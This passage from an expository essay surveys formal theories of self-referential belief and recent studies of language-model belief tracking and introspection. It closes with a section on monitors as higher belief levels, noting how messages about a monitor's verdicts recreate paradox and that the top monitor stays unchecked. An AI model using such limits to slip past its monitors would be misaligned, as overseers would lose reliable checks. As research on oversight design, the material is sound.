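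These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. On a given day, the probability assigned to a particular sentence can be badly wrong. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the algorithm might on day 17 give "p and q" a probability of 0.12 but q alone only 0.01. They describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. It also does not choose actions, and a theorem about what a robot will eventually learn is little help when the robot must decide today whether to switch on a successor.

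### Probabilities with orders

The stratified alternative gives an agent probabilities about probabilities, one order at a time. *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (Gaifman, 2016), a reprint of work from the 1980s, starts with a set of events and adds an operation PR. The event PR(A, Δ) occurs when the "true" probability of an event A falls within the interval Δ. The "true" probability may be an objective chance, an expert's probability, or the probability the agent itself will have when it knows more. The philosopher Brian Skyrms had also defended degrees of belief about degrees of belief, with each order built on the one below.

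In Gaifman's theory, the agent defers to the true probability. Suppose it is 90% sure that an expert gives rain a probability of 0.8, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the expert's figure is 0.3. Its own probability for rain must be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If the expert is the agent's later self, the agent trusts itself without the approximations that logical induction needs.

The agent can also know its own current probabilities exactly, because no event can be like θ and occur exactly when the agent gives it a probability below 0.3. The states of the world can be grouped by what the agent's probabilities are in them, and an agent that knows its probabilities is certain which group it is in. Since the event would depend only on those probabilities, it would include either the whole group or none of it. If it included the whole group, the agent would give it probability 1, so it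 should not occur in that group after all. If it included none of the group, the agent would give it probability 0, so it should occur there, which is also a contradiction.

Gaifman's PR has no written index, but it applies to an event that is already defined, so the order comes from the nesting. Like belief operators, it avoids paradox by leaving out names for sentences. Without those names, it can't express general claims about every sentence the agent has a probability for.

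### What each approach keeps

The table compares these approaches with the typed belief theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. For weaker principles, it covers only Ahrenbach's belief operator without knowledge, because δ makes his full logics inconsistent.

| Approach | Classical logic | Introspection | Self-trust | General claims about all its beliefs | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Yes | Positive, from the next level up | In lower levels only | One level at a time, with those below it | A program can list the beliefs at each finite level |
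| Gaps (Kripke) | Only after closing off | Yes, for sentences with a truth value | Yes, for sentences with a truth value | It can state them, but "none is mistaken" is never true | No |
| Weaker principles (Ahrenbach's belief operator) | Yes | No | Not in general | No | Yes |
| Probabilistic reflection (MIRI) | Yes | Within any margin, but not exactly | Not established | It can state them, but cannot be certain of its own reflection principle | No |
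| Logical induction (Garrabrant and colleagues) | In the limit | Approximately, in the long run | Approximately, in its later self | It can state them and give them probabilities | Yes, but impractical |
| Higher-order probability (Gaifman) | Yes | Yes, exactly | Yes, in its later self | No | Yes, if the set of events is finite |

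## Do language models keep their levels of belief apart?

In each of these approaches, a designer decides what the symbol B can apply to and which principles it obeys, but nobody makes that decision for a language model. A model writes "it will rain", "I'm 80% sure it will rain" and "I tend to be overconfident about rain" in the same English, with no index on "sure" to mark its level. It can write "I do not believe this sentence" just as easily. Since English doesn't require a model to keep its beliefs about the world apart from its beliefs about those beliefs, a model that does so has learned to.

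The contradictions that levels prevent are also less of a threat to a language model. Thomason's agent came to believe everything because it believed every consequence of its beliefs. A language model can accept p and "if p, then q" and still reject q, and it can contradict itself about rain without coming to believe everything. Montague's proof does not need closure under consequence, but it assumes that the agent knows everything provable, and no language model does.

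Levels would guarantee less in a language model than in the typed theories, whose consistency proof starts from a base theory that could be true and covers only what follows by valid reasoning. A model's answers about blocks may contradict one another even when they don't mention its beliefs, and putting an index on every "I believe" would not change that. The model could also misuse the index, since it processes the index like any other text.

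### "I believe p" and "p"

Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models for their 2025 study *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. In one task, a user writes "I believe that p" and asks "Do I believe that p?" The right answer is always yes. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when p was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%, because both models were treating a question about B p as a question about p.

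Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated this task with 18 expressions on ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. With "believe", average accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "vaguely remember" the gap was 50 points, while with "seriously doubt" the models did better on false claims. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, the models checked whether p was true in 43% of answers. When p was false, answers with this check were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for answers without it. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for "believe" and similar verbs. So the models can usually distinguish whether p is true from whether someone believes it, but they often answer the wrong question.

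In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Moore's sentence, "p, but I don't believe that", on Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models. Overall, the models accepted it less often than a normal sentence but more often than a contradiction, as people do. When the speaker was only reading p aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 with it off.

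But the models did not seem to get these answers by thinking about what a speaker believes. When asked what they would say if their evidence supported p but they believed the opposite, they chose "not p". Yet when asked who might say Moore's sentence, they named a speaker in that same position. Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

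Models may not store beliefs and facts separately either. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) studies Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B with short texts in which an object is one colour and a character believes it is another. The paper argues that both colours share a slot, and that the models separate belief from reality by how they route information through it.

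### Injected thoughts

All these tests concern other people's beliefs. A model's statements about itself, such as "I am thinking about bread", are harder to check because usually nobody knows the right answer. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic dealt with this in 2025 by putting the thought into the model himself.

A language model processes text in layers, each passing long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern for bread. He then added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an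 injection, it never claimed to detect one.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before using the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. The injections did not make the models say yes to unrelated questions.

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes without relying on the model's earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of that state, for example of "a thought about bread" rather than just of bread. This last condition is the closest to a level of belief, since it requires one state to be about another. Lindsey says his evidence for it is only indirect.

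Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%, with no false alarms. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't identify what it is. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say yes when asked whether another model had received an injection, so the researchers give more weight to the layers where it rarely said yes to that question.

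A model's denial is also weak evidence. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that in Gemma3-27B, some internal features respond to injections and suppress other features that would normally produce the answer "no". Removing the pattern of activations associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen-32B model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% after it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

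### Noticing a change without a belief about it

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a simple rule could pass such tests. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number is too high would be accurate, but it need not represent anything about its own states. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. Even when "the text was manipulated" was an available answer, the models could not reliably tell the two cases apart. This suggests that they detect unusual states in general rather than injections specifically. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable, and argues that models process information about their internal states and regulate whether to report it before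 they answer.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters could report changes in their own computation. Over 78,000 measurements, their answers were no better than chance. Yet in two of the models, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so their activations contained the information. A model that Ferrara trained to report the changes did so almost perfectly.

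The result may depend on where the experimenter intervenes. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Guessing would give 11% accuracy. The model reached 89.6% when they altered layer 0 but only 37.7% when they altered layer 6, so failure at one layer does not show a general inability. Success is also weak evidence that a model has wider access to its own computation. A probe on the same network before training, when its weights were random, found the altered sentence 37% of the time. The alteration leaves a trace that is easy to read, and a model could learn to report it without such access.

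Anthropic reported in *A global workspace in language models* (2026) that Claude has a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that it can describe when asked what it is thinking about, and that it is less able to report the rest of its processing. In *LLM Introspection* (2026), a review of the injection experiments, Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks that explanations other than introspection can account for much of them. The injection experiments described here used open-weight models or Claude models from 2025 and earlier. Shiller notes that only the companies can directly test the most plausible candidates for introspection.

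Models also show little knowledge of how they will behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would give in to pushback. A model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour just as well, and so did other models' answers about themselves. More capable models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a short misleading addition to a maths problem changed the answers of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in at least nine of ten trials, and both models failed a question about the addition's effect. A sentence that begins "I would" may therefore express a belief about AI systems in general rather than about the model itself.

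### A threshold for self-improvement

John von Neumann suggested in the 1940s that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a similar threshold for self-improvement. A system crosses this threshold when it can form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of the part of itself it is improving. They define introspection as the ability to simulate and evaluate one's own operation, which requires far more than noticing an injected thought.

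Their proofs are about idealised programs. Using Kleene's recursion theorem, they construct a program that runs its own source code inside a simulated computer. They prove that this design allows complete self-modification and that complete self-modification requires a design of this kind. Like Moser and colleagues, they prove that no procedure can decide in general whether a change is an improvement. They also prove that their program is equivalent, in a sense they define, to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

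They argue but do not prove that current language models fall below the threshold. They call what these models have "quasi-introspection" and suggest several possible causes, including the models' incomplete access to themselves and limited depth of computation. They acknowledge that this assessment does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

The threshold also depends on what the system is improving. A bare model would need a description of its own parameters, but an agent that rewrites only the software around the model can read that software in a file. Having a complete description of itself does not mean that a system trusts itself, since Alexander's machine knew exactly which program it was without knowing that it was truthful.

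### Believing what one judges to be unjustified

An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes p and also believes that its evidence does not justify believing p. In an example from *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026), an AI agent reads a program's source code and correctly infers that the program has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but does not identify an error. The warning is mistaken, but the part of the agent that assesses the agent's reasoning accepts it. The agent still believes there is a flaw.

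Separating levels allows an agent to believe at level 0 that there is a flaw and at level 1 that this belief is unjustified, because the two beliefs are consistent. The best argument for a rule that the agent should then give up the level 0 belief is that most such level 1 warnings are right and the agent cannot tell which ones are wrong. Agolli replies that the process that decides which conclusions to keep may use information that the self-assessment lacks.

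Ferrara's probes show that a model can contain information that does not appear in its reports, but Agolli's argument also requires that information to influence what the model does. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) comes closer to showing both, although it concerns pain rather than information about whether an inference was sound. An injected pain state changed a model's behaviour, but its reports of pain exceeded those in matched controls by at most 2.2 percentage points.

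Agolli also argues that a self-assessment can be reliable overall but unreliable in the cases where it disagrees with the agent. Suppose an agent holds 100 conclusions, of which 95 are sound. Its self-assessment rejects three of the five bad ones and seven of the good ones. It is right about 91 of the 100, but following it would discard seven good conclusions along with three bad ones. That may be worthwhile if a bad conclusion would do serious harm. Otherwise it is better to check the ten rejected conclusions. Agolli likewise holds that a negative assessment should be able to prompt a check or delay an action without automatically overruling the belief. Training the agent to avoid such conflicts is risky, because the self-assessment may end up approving whatever the agent believes.

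### Checking one's own meaning

Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, studies how hard it is for a system to check a statement that describes its own meaning. In Young's model, the statement contains ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and constraints rule out some combinations of meanings. The statement is true exactly when at least one combination satisfies all the constraints.

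For example, an AI system might have the principles "be helpful", "be honest" and "protect privacy". "Helpful" can mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests. "Honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. If "helpful" means doing what users ask, "privacy" cannot mean not recording conversations. If "honest" means correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints, so the claim is true.

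With n terms there are 2ⁿ combinations. Young proves that the problem is NP-complete by translating a standard logic problem into it, with terms as variables and constraints as clauses. Young infers that if a system answers complex questions of this kind quickly, it cannot be checking them completely. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as n grows, and many individual cases, like the one with three terms, are easy.

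Self-reference doesn't make the problem harder, because checking the same constraints is just as hard for an outside program. A consistent reading of the principles also may not be the one their author intended.

### A monitor as the next level

A designer could give a language model levels by using separate programs. The model answers questions at level 0, and a monitor at level 1 judges those answers but not its own judgments. The connections between the programs set the order of the levels, so the model's English needs no level indices.

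The monitor should not inherit the soundness schema, because it would then approve every answer. A useful monitor needs evidence of its own, and a copy of the model may make the same mistakes as the model. A probe does not rely on the model's reports about itself, but training it requires cases where the right answer is known. Rubin and colleagues trained each of their probes on 288 labelled trials.

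Messages about the monitor can bring the paradox back. If the monitor is supposed to accept every true message and no others, it has no correct verdict on "the monitor will not accept this message". The designer can make it refuse every message about its own verdicts and leave those to a second monitor, as with κ. But the monitor then has to recognise such messages even when they refer to a verdict only by description, as "the last entry in the log is correct" can.

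Two models that monitor each other need a common ordering, as Bill and Sue did. If dates provide it, each model can judge the other's latest verdict only by issuing a later one. Adding more monitors above them still leaves the highest one unchecked, and no monitor can certify that every verdict in the system, including its own, is correct.
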